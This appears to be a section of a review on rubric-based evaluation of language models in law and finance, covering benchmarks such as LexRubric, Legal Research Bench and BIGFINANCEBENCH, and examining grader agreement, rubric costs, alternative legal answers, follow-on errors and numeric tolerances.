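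The uncertainty standard separates doubts that asking the user could resolve from doubts that would remain, the same distinction that mattered in the study of physicians' disagreement. The remaining doubts in medicine usually reflect a lack of research, but in law they often arise because two judges could read the same clause differently, and more research may not settle which reading will win.

The standard with no medical counterpart covers requests to break the law, abuse legal procedures or exploit loopholes. People ask for harmful medical advice too, but legal advice very often concerns an opponent. For example, a landlord who asks how to make a tenant leave may want to serve a lawful notice or to frighten her out. The reply has to help with the notice and refuse to help with the intimidation.

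### Checking rubrics against stronger and weaker models

Chen and colleagues added a quality check that can find faults a human reviewer misses. They had three Qwen3 models answer every question. The models have 235 billion, 14 billion and 4 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model, and the researchers expected the largest to do best. They flagged a task if a smaller model clearly beat a larger one or if the scores were too close together. An AI workflow then looked for defects in the rubric and proposed repairs, and legal experts reviewed each change. The researchers discarded tasks that still did not separate the models.

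The check makes sense because a bad criterion can reward a bad answer. Suppose a rubric gives 8 points for citing a statute that no longer applies. A model that has learned the new law will score lower than one that hasn't, and the reversed scores will lead an expert to the mistake in the rubric.

This approach risks being circular, because the researchers assume that the larger model gives the better answer, then revise or remove tasks on which it doesn't score higher. Suppose a test has 100 tasks, all with sound rubrics. The larger model scores 0.70 and the smaller one 0.50 on 90 of them, and the scores are reversed on the other ten. The averages across all 100 tasks are 0.68 and 0.52. If the researchers discard the ten exceptions, the gap grows from 0.16 to 0.20, and the test no longer shows that the smaller model is sometimes better. Removing tasks on which all three models score alike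 can also hide a weakness they share.

The expert review reduces this risk for repaired rubrics, but not for discarded tasks. Of the 872 tasks the experts annotated, 649 remain. Publishing the models' scores on the discarded tasks would show how much the selection matters, and repeating the check with another developer's models would show whether it favours Qwen's strengths. Two of the three highest-scoring models on LexRubric are Qwen models, and so is the grader. A bias in the grader is unlikely to explain this, because GLM-5.1, Kimi K2.6 and GPT-5 ranked the 18 tested models almost identically when they did the grading instead. But these graders scored answers to the same 649 tasks, so their rankings can't show whether the task selection was biased.

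### LexRubric's results

Kimi K2.6 scored 75.2% and Qwen3.6-Max-Preview 75.1%, a difference within the margin of error. Claude Sonnet 4.6 got 69.2% and GPT-5.2 got 56.4%. Newer models have since replaced most of these. Three of the five models built for legal work scored below 11%, though two of those three were designed mainly for other countries' law. LegalOne-8B, a small Chinese legal model, scored 65.1% and beat several much larger general models.

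Most of the strong models did better on exam questions than on consultations. Kimi K2.6, for example, scored 81.6% on exam questions and 72.8% on consultations. The consultation tasks have more than twice as many criteria on average, and require a model to work out what the user wants as well as what the law is. A benchmark made only of exam questions would have made these models look better at advising the public.

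This benchmark also has a hard subset, made up of 117 tasks on which every model scored below 75%. The best result on it was 51.3%. As with PRBench, scores drop partly because of how the tasks were selected, since no model could have averaged 75% or more on them.

Three legal experts checked the grader on answers by six models to 50 tasks. They agreed with it on 79.4% of verdicts, with an average kappa of 0.59, very close to PRBench's result. The experts and the grader ranked 90% of the pairs of models in the same order, differing on one or two of the 15 pairs. But Chen and colleagues do not report how often the experts agreed with one another, so readers cannot tell whether the grader agrees with a lawyer as often as another lawyer would. Nagl finds that this omission is common in legal studies.

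### The cost of writing rubrics

Chen and colleagues paid each expert between $44 and $74 per task, and three experts worked on every task. The total was about $154,000, or $177 for each of the 872 annotated tasks. For the 649 tasks that remained, the total works out to $237 per task and about $12.50 per criterion. At $177 per task, a legal benchmark with as many tasks as HealthBench would cost almost $900,000.

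Shi and colleagues report that each PLawBench question took an average of three expert hours, or about 2,550 hours for all 850. Each question has almost 15 criteria, so this is about 12 minutes per criterion, including the time spent on the question and the reference answer. At $50 an hour for a lawyer's time, each question would cost $150, close to LexRubric's figure. In countries where lawyers charge several times that rate, the benchmark would cost several times as much.

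Experts also have to rewrite legal rubrics more often than medical ones. A translated health rubric needs some changes, as the Japanese work showed, but adapting a legal rubric for another country means changing the law in almost every task's criteria. New statutes also make old criteria wrong. Shi and colleagues found that most of the models whose errors they analysed sometimes cited repealed or outdated statutes, and an unmaintained benchmark will eventually give credit for that mistake.

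Testing the grader is much cheaper than writing the tasks. For LexRubric, the experts' verdicts cost about $221 in total, or 0.14% of the cost of writing the tasks. Each expert received roughly $1.50 per task. If they judged all six answers against an average of 19 criteria, they gave 114 verdicts for that $1.50, and such low pay may have led them to hurry. Chen and colleagues could have spent ten times as much on the test and still kept it below 2% of the writing budget.

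### What transfers unchanged

Both benchmarks kept HealthBench's yes-or-no criteria, and their instructions to authors allow only one requirement per criterion. Agreement was roughly 80% in both tests, which suggests that the format works about as well outside medicine. Authors still find the one-requirement rule hard to follow. In one LexRubric example, the question is who gets paid first when a car is subject to a mortgage, a pledge and a repair shop's claim for an unpaid bill. The tested model put the three in the right order and gave correct reasons. But it got no points for a criterion that required both citing Article 456 of the Civil Code and stating that the repair shop comes first, because it left out the article number.

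PLawBench departs from this format by letting graders award part of the points for a criterion and give credit for reasoning only if the steps come in the correct logical order. Separate yes-or-no criteria miss whether correct statements add up to a legal argument. Chen and colleagues object that PLawBench's approach makes the grader interpret several requirements at once. Current evidence doesn't show which method is better, because PLawBench's test compared total scores with those of human experts, while LexRubric's compared individual verdicts.

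The method of weighting criteria also carries over with its arithmetic unchanged, but each profession has to decide what deserves 10 points. PRBench's lawyers used the extreme values more often than its finance experts did, so a model that scores 0.60 in both fields may have made different kinds of mistakes in each.

Sorting criteria into categories is as useful in law as in medicine, though the categories have different names. Kimi K2.6 beat Claude Sonnet 4.6 by six points overall on LexRubric, but scored 42.6% on ethics and safety, compared with Claude's 72.7%. A legal aid service might reasonably prefer Claude for that reason, but it should first consider that the ethics and safety category has only 500 criteria in the whole benchmark and 11 in the exam tasks.

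Developers can also reuse HealthBench's procedure for testing a grader, but they need new expert verdicts for each new profession, language or legal system to find out which grader to trust. In PRBench, GPT-4.1 matched the experts about as well as they matched each other, but Claude Haiku 4.5 did not.

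## Law: several defensible answers and errors that decide the case

Yes-or-no criteria work about as well in law as in medicine, but they are harder to write because the same advice can be right in one state and wrong in another, and lawyers who agree on the facts can argue well for opposite results.

### What makes a legal answer right

*Legal Research Bench* (Drozdov, Chen and colleagues, 2026) includes a question about a haulage company in Virginia. The company chose two refrigerated trailers from a manufacturer, and a finance company then bought them for $85,000 each and leased them to the haulage company for 60 months. The compressors in both trailers failed four months after delivery, and the manufacturer filed for bankruptcy two months later. The lease contains no warranty from the finance company and makes the payments unconditional. The haulage company has stopped paying and wants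 to know whether it may.

Whether a business must pay rent for a trailer that can't keep food cold depends on the governing jurisdiction, which is Virginia, and on binding authority, meaning the statutes and court decisions a Virginia court has to follow. A Texas ruling might persuade a Virginia judge but wouldn't bind one. The main authority here is Article 2A of the Uniform Commercial Code, a model statute on leases that Virginia has adopted. Under its rules for finance leases, a business that has accepted the goods generally has to keep paying and take its complaints to the manufacturer, though most people would probably feel it shouldn't owe rent. The authority must also be in force at the relevant time, so Drozdov and colleagues put a date on questions whose answers may change.

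The lawyer then has to apply the rule to the facts. Whether this was a finance lease depends on details such as who chose the trailers and whether the haulage company saw the purchase agreement before it signed the lease. An answer that states Article 2A correctly but omits these details leaves out much of the lawyer's work.

German legal education turns this work into a fixed sequence, and *BenGER* (Nagl, Mayrhofer and colleagues, 2026) bases a benchmark on it. The writer names the legal rule to be tested, defines its requirements, applies them to the facts and only then states the result. In a mock exam about a city that banned feeding pigeons, the council had adopted the ban although it was not on the meeting's agenda, and a resident sued after the city ordered him to stop feeding the birds. A student would state that the order requires a valid ban, set out what a valid council vote requires,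 ask whether this vote met those requirements, and conclude. A student who writes only "the resident wins" shows almost none of the required reasoning, even if that answer is correct. For the same reason, PLawBench, the Chinese benchmark by Shi and colleagues, scores case analyses separately on the conclusion, the facts, the reasoning and the statutes.

Suppose courts disagree about whether a missing agenda item makes a ban invalid. One student argues that the ban is invalid because councillors had no chance to prepare, and another argues that it is valid because the whole council was present and voted anyway. Both answers are defensible. More facts might have settled some of the physicians' disagreements over HealthBench replies, but they wouldn't settle this one, because it is about what the law requires.

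Under German law, an examiner must not mark an answer as wrong if it is defensible and the candidate argues for it consistently and with weighty reasons, according to Nagl's October 2026 survey of exam law and grading research. Courts fully review whether examiners followed this rule, but leave most judgments about persuasiveness and structure to the examiner. A defensible answer with thin reasons can still earn fewer points than one with strong reasons, because the rule protects only the candidate's conclusion.

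Legal benchmarks often leave out questions that have several defensible answers. Drozdov and colleagues include a question only if its answer is objective enough for attorneys to agree on. Some of their questions involve conflicting authorities, but each still has one correct answer, such as an account of which precedent controls. The models they tested gave fully correct answers to 20.4% of the questions that required reconciling several authorities, compared with 29.9% of the others. Such benchmarks provide little evidence of how a grader model treats two good answers that contradict each other.

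### When a sound answer ends early

Nagl gives an example of why an ordinary points list fails here. An exam has two questions, A (4 points) and B (6 points), and B arises only if the answer to A is yes. A might be whether the parties made a contract, and B whether one of them broke it.

Suppose one student argues flawlessly that there was no contract, which is a defensible view. She earns all 4 points for A and has no reason to discuss B. A second student argues equally well that there was a contract, then gives a mediocre answer to B and earns 3 of its 6 points.

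| Student | Points earned | Share of all 10 points | Share of the points that apply |
|---|---|---|---|
| No contract, stops at A | 4 | 40% | 4 of 4, or 100% |
| Contract, continues to B | 7 | 70% | 7 of 10, or 70% |

Dividing by 10 penalizes the first student for stopping where the law required. BenGER's conversion to German grades requires at least 50 of 100 raw points to pass, so she would fail. Dividing by 4 gives her a perfect score for less than half the work, so other students would soon learn to end their answers early.

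HealthBench's formula would give her 40%, and its yes-or-no verdicts would not distinguish a step she rightly skipped from one she forgot. A legal rubric needs a third verdict, "not applicable", and a record of why the step is missing. Its designers would still have to choose which denominator to use.

One solution is to give the other route its own points. Suppose the examiner adds 6 points for students who find no contract, with 3 for answering the strongest argument that there was one and 3 for checking whether the claimant could recover the money without a contract. If the first student does only one of these, she also gets 7 out of 10. Nagl recommends weighting such a route so that equal performance earns equal points, whatever its length, since a shorter route can require more thought. Another solution is to change the task so that everyone can earn the same 10 points. German exams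 can do this by asking for an auxiliary opinion, in which the student answers B even if A has already decided the case.

If the dispute affects only the result, the rubric doesn't need a second path. For the pigeon question, the criterion "concludes that the ban is invalid" penalises half the good answers, while "discusses whether the missing agenda item makes the ban invalid, and gives a reason" accepts either conclusion. The second criterion is easy to write, but it can reward a weak reason as much as a strong one unless the rubric also has criteria for the quality of the argument.

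### When one mistake causes the next

Suppose an employee has 21 days from receiving his dismissal letter to challenge the dismissal. The letter arrived on 1 May and he filed his claim on 23 May, a day late. A student misreads the date of arrival as 3 May, correctly adds 21 days to get 24 May, and concludes that the claim was in time. The rubric gives 2 points for the date of arrival, 3 for the deadline and 5 for the conclusion. A grader who compares each step with the reference answer would give the student no points, although the student made only one mistake and reasoned correctly from it.

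The second and third steps are follow-on errors. Nagl reports that an administrative court in Braunschweig held in 2018 that an examiner may not count the same error twice. A rubric can follow this rule by testing the later steps against the student's earlier finding. The criterion for the deadline becomes "correctly adds 21 days to the student's date of arrival", and the student gets 8 points out of 10. The examiner must still judge how much weight to give the original mistake.

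The same approach works for the contract question, provided the grader distinguishes the possible reasons for a missing or faulty step.

| What the student does | How to grade B | What the rubric needs |
|---|---|---|
| Denies A on good grounds | B does not apply | A second path with its own points |
| Denies A on good grounds when the task requires B anyway | As usual | Criteria for B that do not depend on A |
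| Denies A wrongly | Against the student's own decision on A | A rule for how much the first mistake costs |
| Gets A right and makes a new mistake in B | The new mistake counts | Ordinary criteria |
| Takes a route that nobody foresaw | An examiner decides | A way to flag the answer |

Answers that contradict themselves are also hard to grade. If a student denies on page two that a contract exists but assumes on page five that it does, the grader must not pick whichever line of reasoning earns more points.

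Nagl found no study that had tested an automatic grader of legal answers on alternative paths or follow-on errors. He proposes a simple test for follow-on errors. A researcher takes a real answer, changes one early decision and rewrites the later steps to match. The score should change only as much as the examiner's rule allows. If the researcher adds a new mistake to a later step, the grader should still find it.

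Follow-on credit makes sense in an exam, which tests what a student can do, but it is much less useful for grading advice to a client. The adviser in the example would tell the employee that his claim was in time when it was already too late, and the correct arithmetic wouldn't help him. A benchmark's developers therefore have to choose between measuring a model's skill and measuring whether someone could rely on its answer.

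### One error can sink the answer

Drozdov and colleagues measured whether a lawyer could rely on the answer. Practising attorneys wrote a rubric for each of the 413 questions, with an average of 9.4 criteria. They judged every criterion necessary for a correct answer and all of them together sufficient. A response passes only if it meets all of them and the sources it cites check out. This is stricter than the gates in some health benchmarks, where only a dangerous error causes a failure.

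Claude Opus 4.8, the best of 13 models released between February and June 2026, earned 85.4% of the available points but got only 42.9% of the questions fully right under this rule. About 41% of failures involved at least one of the criteria with the highest weight, which include the central legal conclusion. In 4.3% of all runs, the response met every criterion but failed the source check. Kimi K2.6 did this on the question about the trailers, where it made 174 searches and other tool calls and met every criterion but cited no authority.

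All-pass grading can also distort results. The models passed 41.8% of questions with six or fewer criteria and 15.2% of those with 13 or more. Longer rubrics may belong to harder questions, but splitting one requirement into three also creates more chances to fail. The grader model's mistakes also matter more, as they do with gates. In a check against attorneys that covered only 45 answers, GPT-5.4, the chosen grader, wrongly failed about 10% of the criteria that the attorneys considered met. If such mistakes fell at random, a perfect answer with nine criteria would pass only about 37% of the time. But the grader and the attorney majority agreed on the overall result for 86.7% of the answers, so the mistakes must have been concentrated in a few of them.

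Requiring an answer to meet every criterion also rules out defensible alternatives that skip one. The rule suits the objective questions in this benchmark, but Drozdov and colleagues acknowledge that it excludes matters such as strategy, negotiation and advice under uncertainty.

In *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad*, Karp, Kubaszewska and colleagues (2025) gave three models the exam for members of Poland's National Appeal Chamber, which decides disputes over public contracts. The models were GPT-4.1, Claude 4 Sonnet and Bielik, a Polish open model. The exam has 50 multiple-choice questions and a written part, in which candidates have two hours to analyse a case. The models did well enough on the multiple-choice questions, but the official committee failed all three written judgments.

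The researchers also had a grader model mark the judgments, using the committee's criteria and the correct legal analysis. According to Nagl, the grader gave them 85 to 90 points out of 100, while the committee had given them 8 to 37 because of cardinal errors, any one of which can be serious enough to fail an answer. Karp and colleagues list invented content, wrong citations and weak argument among the models' faults.

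Ordinary penalties are too small to close the gap. Even if the grader had detected the errors, lowering the score from 85 to 37 would have meant subtracting 48 points, which would take five separate faults at HealthBench's maximum penalty of 10 points per criterion. A more practical remedy is to list the cardinal errors before grading and cap the mark of any answer that contains one. But examiners disagree about which errors belong on such a list, and nobody has tested whether one would have helped in the Polish case, where the grader might still have missed the errors.

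A grader model with the right criteria and the right answer can still be badly wrong about whether a judgment is acceptable. The evidence here is three judgments on one case, all written by models from 2025. That is too little to estimate how often grader models make this mistake.

### What a points scheme adds

The best evidence for legal rubrics comes from experiments that gave the same grader different amounts of information. In *GradeLegal*, Al Zubaer, Wendlinger and colleagues (2026) had 27 models grade German students' exam answers. There were 16 public law answers on the pigeon case and 71 criminal law answers on a case about a driver who had altered her car's inspection sticker. Each model graded every answer with the case alone, with a points scheme, with a sample solution, and with both the scheme and the solution.

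The researchers compared the results with human grades using quadratic weighted kappa, a version of kappa for ordered grades. It weights each disagreement by the square of its size, so a gap of four points counts 16 times as much as a gap of one.

| Model and subject | Neither | Points scheme | Sample solution | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, public law | 0.58 | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.91 |
| GPT-5, criminal law | 0.31 | 0.56 | 0.39 | 0.60 |
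| GPT-5.1, public law | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.47 | 0.36 |
| GPT-5.1, criminal law | 0.18 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.09 |

GPT-5 gained more from the points scheme than from the sample solution, although the solution contains more law. A sample solution shows what a perfect answer looks like, but a grader also has to know how many points each part is worth. Human graders also agreed more closely when they had a points scheme. In a related German study that Nagl cites, the spread between them was 5.25 points without a scheme and 2.94 with one.

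GPT-5.1's agreement with the human graders instead fell whenever it received more help. The cause is unclear, but the drop doesn't seem to be a trend in newer models, because GPT-5.2's agreement rose from 0.36 to 0.87 in public law when it had both documents. This is a good reason to test each new grader model with the rubric it will use, even if its predecessor did well.

The 0.91 figure equals the agreement between the course instructor and human assistants who used the same scheme. But it comes from 16 answers to one question, and this kind of agreement can be high even when many grades are wrong. GPT-5 gave exactly the right grade to 29% of the public law answers and was off by two points or more on about a third of them, on a scale where 4 out of 18 is a pass. In criminal law, it was off by at least two points on 58% of the answers. The criminal law answers were take-home papers more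 than four times as long, and a legal expert wrote the grading scheme for them after the exam, so it may not match the weights the original graders had in mind.

Results from the United States suggest the same. Nagl summarises a study of 205 answers to four law school finals. GPT-5's grades correlated with the professors' at 0.78 to 0.93 when it had a compressed version of the professor's rubric, and at 0.66 to 0.80 with only a simple prompt. When the researchers examined the largest differences, they found mistakes by both the professors and the model.

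A grader can also do well with general criteria if it has a good reference answer. Nagl and colleagues had GPT-5.4-mini compare German case solutions with an expert's solution and score them on ten general qualities, including the legal basis, the application to the facts and the structure. Its scores correlated at 0.76 with the average of three human graders who didn't know who had written each solution. Kappa for agreement on whether a solution should pass was 0.60. The test had 45 solutions, 15 of them by models. The grader and the humans disagreed most about presentation and about results reached by a different route from the reference solution. German law protects candidates who take a different route.

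### Rubrics taken from court judgments

Lee, On and colleagues (2025) used 24,406 Korean court judgments to avoid the cost of having experts write each rubric in *Evaluating Legal Reasoning Traces with Legal Issue Tree Rubrics*. A language model turned each judgment into a tree. The top of the tree is what the claimant wants, such as payment under a life insurance policy. The next level contains the issues on which the claim depends, such as whether the death was an accident, and lower levels contain narrower issues, such as whether choking or an existing illness caused the death. Each branch records what the parties argued and what the court decided.

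The model being tested is given the facts and predicts the court's order. It gets 5 points if the order is right, up to 2 for finding the issues and up to 3 for deciding them as the court did. Suppose a case has four issues below the main claim. A response that finds three of them, decides two correctly and predicts the wrong order gets 1.5 + 1.5 + 0 = 3 points. One that guesses the order correctly and discusses no issues gets 5. The scoring therefore gives half the points for a bare result, which a law examiner would least want to reward. The best model averaged 5.71 out of 10.

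The criteria are unusually clear. Two groups of lawyers graded responses to 44 cases and agreed with an alpha of 0.87, a measure related to kappa that also works for numerical scores. The stronger grader models agreed with the lawyers much less, at 0.62 to 0.74. When the models erred, they were mostly too lenient, accepting legal concepts that were similar to the correct one but not the same. This is a serious fault in a legal grader, because a lawyer who confuses two similar concepts can lose a case.

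Lee and colleagues left out cases in which judges have discretion, for example over the length of a prison sentence. Even in the remaining cases, the rubric treats one court's reasoning as the only correct answer. A response that argues well for the losing side loses the 5 points for the order and probably some for the issues, even if a higher court later agrees with it. Such a rubric is appropriate for testing predictions of judgments, but not for grading legal argument.

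Legal Research Bench, which uses attorney-written criteria, reports the more favourable comparison between graders and lawyers. On 341 criteria, three grader models agreed with the majority verdict of three attorneys at kappas of 0.71 to 0.73, while the attorneys agreed with one another at 0.64. This method of comparison favours the graders, as it does in the similar comparisons with physicians, but the result still suggests that a grader can apply precise criteria to objective legal questions about as well as an attorney can. The result doesn't extend to questions on which good lawyers differ.

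### When examiners read the same rule differently

Akarajaradwong, Lertprasertphakorn and colleagues (2026), in *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners*, tested how grader models behave when good lawyers disagree. Three examiners trained by the Thai Bar Council and 26 models graded the same 15 answers to bar exam questions. Every grader had the question, the official grading rules and a reference answer.

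The official rules have eight levels, based on whether the result is correct and how good the reasoning is. An answer with the right result gets at most 1 point out of 10 if its reasoning is unusable, and 7 or 8 if its reasoning is good. One question was about a company bound by its director's dealings with someone who had acted in good faith. The reference answer relies on Section 1023/1 of the Civil and Commercial Code, which contains the exception for good faith. Some candidates reached the right result but cited only Section 1023, the general rule.

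The rules don't specify how many points to deduct for this omission. Two examiners gave such answers 6 to 8 points, presumably because the candidates had understood the situation. The third gave them 1 or 2, which is also reasonable, since the section the candidates cited doesn't support the result without the exception they left out.

Of the 26 grader models, 22 gave scores in or near the range of the two lenient examiners, and three fell between them and the strict examiner. Only GPT-5.4 Nano came close to the strict examiner, with an average of 2.33, and it didn't do so consistently. The pattern held for large and small models from different companies. Across all 15 answers, three leading models agreed with one another much more than the examiners did (alpha of 0.77 versus 0.36). This made the models look far more reliable, but much of their agreement came from scoring like the same two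 lenient examiners.

Developers usually choose the grader that agrees best with a group of experts. When the experts are split two to one, this method favours a grader that follows the majority, and the minority's reading disappears from the benchmark. Nagl suggests checking graders against a set of acceptable grades in such cases. He cites research in which graders chosen using a single correct label performed up to 31% worse.

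The finding rests on very little data, since the sharp split concerns three answers to one question and a single examiner represents the strict view. The split is also between graders scoring the same answer, so the study doesn't show that grader models reject a different answer that is also defensible.

It is also not strong evidence against rubrics written for a particular task. The Thai rules are general and apply to every question. An examiner writing a rubric for this question could have settled the matter with one line, such as "deduct 4 points if the answer omits Section 1023/1". The examiners' alpha was 0.75 on the ten answers to the other two questions, where the rules left less room for interpretation. But rubric writers often discover such gaps only after reading some answers. Nagl recommends that an examiner who then changes the rubric regrade every script graded under the old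 version.

### Comparing answers without a rubric

Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) make the most direct challenge to rubrics in *JudgmentBench*. They recruited 51 lawyers with a median of ten years' experience and gave them 30 tasks from BigLaw Bench, a private test by the legal AI company Harvey. The tasks resemble work at large US firms, such as preparing questions for jurors or revising a clause in a client's favour. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the answers, under instructions to produce excellent, good or intermediate work in six respects, including depth, precision and willingness to take a position.

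A lawyer scored the three answers with Harvey's rubric on some tasks, and on others compared them in pairs and chose the better one. The researchers measured how well each method recovered the intended order of quality, using a rank correlation where 1 is the correct order and −1 is the reverse. The correlation was 0.91 for pairwise comparison and 0.15 for rubric scoring. Pairwise comparison was also faster, with a median of 1.9 minutes per comparison versus 4.7 minutes per rubric score.

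The gap is much smaller for individual judgments. Lawyers preferred the answer with the higher intended quality 66.9% of the time, while rubric scores put it ahead 54.2% of the time. Pooling many judgments magnifies the difference. Each pair of quality levels in each task had about 17 comparisons. If each comparison is right 67% of the time and the errors are independent, a majority of 17 will be right more than nine times out of ten. If the rubric measures something other than the intended quality, adding graders won't improve its scores in the same way, because it only makes the average more precise.

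Harvey's rubrics probably did measure something else, at least in part. In about three quarters of the comparisons on single criteria, the better and the worse answer got the same points. One task, on choosing the right form for a filing, had only two criteria, which could hardly capture differences in nuance or depth. The result is therefore a warning about using a short list of required content to rank answers that all contain most of it. Rubrics written to capture depth and judgment might do better, and other researchers can test this with the published data.

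Length also explains much of the advantage. The answer intended to be better was longer in 99.3% of the comparisons. The researchers therefore rewrote some of the weaker answers to be longer than the excellent ones and asked the lawyers to judge 300 pairs again. The excellent answers' win rate in these pairs fell from 70.3% to 43.7%.

If length helps the longer answer as much as it hurts the shorter one, its effect is half the difference between these figures, or 13.3 percentage points. The excellent answers' original win rate was 20.3 points above chance, so about 66% of their advantage was associated with length. The remaining 7 points imply that they would win 57% of comparisons between answers of equal length. Yang and colleagues caution that length may be part of quality, since a careful legal analysis covers more exceptions, and that the rewriting may have changed more than the length.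 They didn't repeat the rubric scoring on the rewritten answers, so the 57% can't be compared directly with the rubrics' 54.2%.

A preference for one answer over another doesn't tell a developer the reasons for it, even if lawyers are better at comparing answers than at scoring them. A developer who learns that lawyers prefer model X to model Y doesn't know whether Y cited a repealed statute or just gave shorter answers. Yang and colleagues accept much of this, and suggest that rubrics are still useful for finding out why one answer is better and for checking what a score measures.

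In exams, the objection to pairwise comparison is also legal. German candidates are entitled to the essential reasons for their grade, and "two other scripts were better" would not be enough. Their grade would also depend on who else sat the exam. Nagl therefore considers pairwise comparison better suited to ranking models than to grading students.

A grader can also use a rubric to compare two answers. In the study of US law school finals, this worked about as well as scoring each answer separately. Nobody has yet tested having the grader compare each answer with a few fixed examples and give a reason for every criterion. That method might keep some of the accuracy of comparison while still showing the writer what went wrong.

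## Finance: exact figures, stated assumptions and advice

Many finance answers can be checked against a company's accounts, so they are easier to grade than answers on a disputed point of law. But an analyst who looks up last year's revenue may also have to say what the company is worth, whether a client should buy its shares and whether its profits will grow, and these four questions need different kinds of grading.

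| Question | What makes an answer correct | How to grade it |
|---|---|---|
| What was the company's revenue in 2024? | The company's published accounts | Exact check, with a stated unit and tolerance |
| What is the company worth? | Reasonable assumptions, and a figure that follows from them | Both: a rubric for the assumptions and an exact check of the calculation |
| Should this client buy its shares? | The client's situation and the rules that apply | Rubric with a gate for serious faults, plus exact checks of any sums |
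| Will its profits grow next year? | What happens next year | Both: a rubric for the reasoning now and an exact check against events later |

### Figures from company filings

Questions in the early finance benchmarks were mostly about figures that companies had already published. FinQA, from 2021, has 8,281 questions about financial reports, according to *Enhancing Financial Question Answering* (2026). Each solution is a small executable program, according to *FrontierFinance* (Zhang, Koyluoglu and colleagues, 2026). ConvFinQA extended the format to conversations. A user might ask for revenue in 2020, then in 2019, then for the percentage change, so a mistake in the first answer can make the third wrong.

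FinanceBench followed in 2023 with 10,231 questions about companies' filings, the reports they must publish for investors. Its developers made only 150 of them public. The filings for these 150 questions average 143 pages, according to *AgenticRAG* (2026), so much of the work is finding the right line. *Enhancing Q&A with Domain-Specific Fine-Tuning and Iterative Reasoning* (2024) sorted the 141 public questions that were still usable. Of these, 53 require a single figure, 47 require a complex calculation, and only nine require the model to calculate something and then judge whether the result is healthy.

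In the original FinanceBench study, GPT-4-Turbo with a document search tool answered 81% of the questions wrongly or not at all, according to *Fine-Grained Benchmark Generation for Comprehensive Evaluation of Foundation Models* (2026). Zhang and colleagues now consider benchmarks of this kind largely saturated and warn that models may have memorised some of the answers. Models also do well on harder calculations. Qwen 3.8 Max scored 88% on 238 difficult questions from another test, FinanceReasoning, in the *Benchmark of 90+ LLMs in Finance* by the analyst site AIMultiple.

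Grading even an exact figure requires deciding which answers count as the same number. Filings often state amounts in millions, so "157,702" in a table may mean $157.7 billion, and a reply of "$157,702" would be wrong by a factor of a million. *BIGFINANCEBENCH* (Wang, Meinhardt and colleagues, 2026) therefore required its question writers to state the unit and the rounding rule in the question. The writers rounded only at the last step of their calculations. If an intermediate value had endless decimals, they set a margin for it and checked that every value within that margin gave the correct final figure.

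A percentage tolerance can hide a large mistake in a large total. One of the benchmark's questions asks how much Spotify's executives would receive if a buyer paid $800 a share. The reference answer is $23.7 billion, and the rubric accepts anything within 1%, or $237 million. One executive's payout is $223.7 million, so an answer that omits it could still pass the check on the total. The rubric has a separate criterion for his payout, but it is worth only 2 of the 31 points.

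Two figures can differ because they use different definitions, and no tolerance can settle which is right. A published example from *Finance Agent v2* (2026), a test of analysts' work by the AI evaluation company Vals AI, asks whether the US health insurer Centene had to pay policyholders a rebate in 2020 or 2025. Insurers owe rebates when they spend less than a minimum share of their premiums on medical care, either 80% or 85% depending on the plan. Centene's 2020 medical costs were 86.22% of its premium revenue but 83.11% of its premium and service revenue combined, which is below the higher minimum. Both calculations are accurate, but Centene's own definition uses premium revenue alone.

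Vals AI wants every question to allow only one interpretation and one answer. The response it published got full marks for concluding that Centene as a whole owed no rebate in either year. But the same response includes a note that the minimum applies to individual plans, and that Centene had recorded liabilities under it of $238 million at the end of 2020 and $294 million at the end of 2025. A reader could fairly conclude that Centene did owe rebates. Even a question about published accounts can have more than one defensible answer if it doesn't specify whether it means the whole company or its parts.

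### A valuation and its assumptions

Suppose a business will produce 10 million in cash next year, and this amount will grow by 2% a year forever. To value it, an analyst chooses a discount rate, the yearly return an investor would demand for taking the risk, and uses a standard formula:

value = next year's cash flow / (discount rate − growth rate)

At a discount rate of 8%, the business is worth 10 / 0.06, or 166.7 million. At 9%, it is worth 10 / 0.07, or 142.9 million. Two competent analysts could easily differ by one percentage point on the rate, and their valuations would then differ by almost 24 million.

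It is better to check whether the figure follows from the rate that the answer states, and to assess the rate under a second criterion, than to require one exact figure. If the rubric's author used 8% and wrote the criterion "gives a value of 166.7 million", an analyst who chose 9% and calculated correctly would fail. A tolerance of 15% would let that analyst pass, but would also accept someone who chose 8% and made an arithmetic mistake of 20 million.

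| Answer | "Gives 166.7 million" | "The figure follows from the stated rate" | "Gives sound reasons for the rate" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8% with sound reasons, 166.7 million | Met | Met | Met |
| 9% with sound reasons, 142.9 million | Not met | Met | Met |
| 9% with sound reasons, 166.7 million | Met | Not met | Met |
| 3% with no reasons, 1,000 million | Not met | Met | Not met |

The third answer contradicts itself but still meets the first criterion. The third criterion is needed for answers like the last one, because correct arithmetic can produce an absurd valuation from an absurd rate. The question must also specify when the 10 million arrives. If the business has just earned it, next year's cash flow is 10.2 million and the value at 8% is 170 million.

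Lau, Dücker and colleagues (2026) grade investment banking work in much this way in *BankerToolBench*. They assess whether the method and assumptions are appropriate, and separately whether the spreadsheet carries out the chosen method correctly. *FinAutoRubric* (2026), a benchmark of 100 questions from analysts, also separates figures and facts from judgments. Graders compare the figures and facts with reference values, and grade the judgments on the thesis, the evidence and the reasoning.

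Wang and colleagues instead require each question to state any assumption that isn't obvious, and every expert using a legitimate method should reach the same final figure. One question asks by how much the software company Dayforce overstates its adjusted profit if the reader treats software development costs as a real expense. Accountants can disagree about that treatment, but under the stated assumption the answer is $90.1 million. This makes it possible to check answers exactly, but not to test whether a model would have chosen a sensible assumption by itself.

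Finance Agent v2 gives fewer instructions because Vals AI expects a model to know each industry's conventions. Analysts need this knowledge, but if an industry has two accepted conventions, a tight tolerance on the final figure tests whether the model chose the same one as the author. On a question that called for a full valuation model, GPT-5.4 Nano's figures were close to the rubric's targets but not close enough to earn the points. Either rounding errors or slightly different assumptions could have caused this, and the score doesn't show which.

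### A good score with the wrong total

Additive scoring has a weakness when the client needs one number. Suppose the rubric for the valuation gives 5 points for identifying the cash flow, 5 for the growth rate, 10 for a reasoned discount rate, 10 for the formula and 10 for the value. An answer whose only mistake is a misplaced decimal point, which puts the value at 16.7 million, still earns 30 of the 40 points, or 75%, even though a seller who relied on it would sell the business for a tenth of its value.

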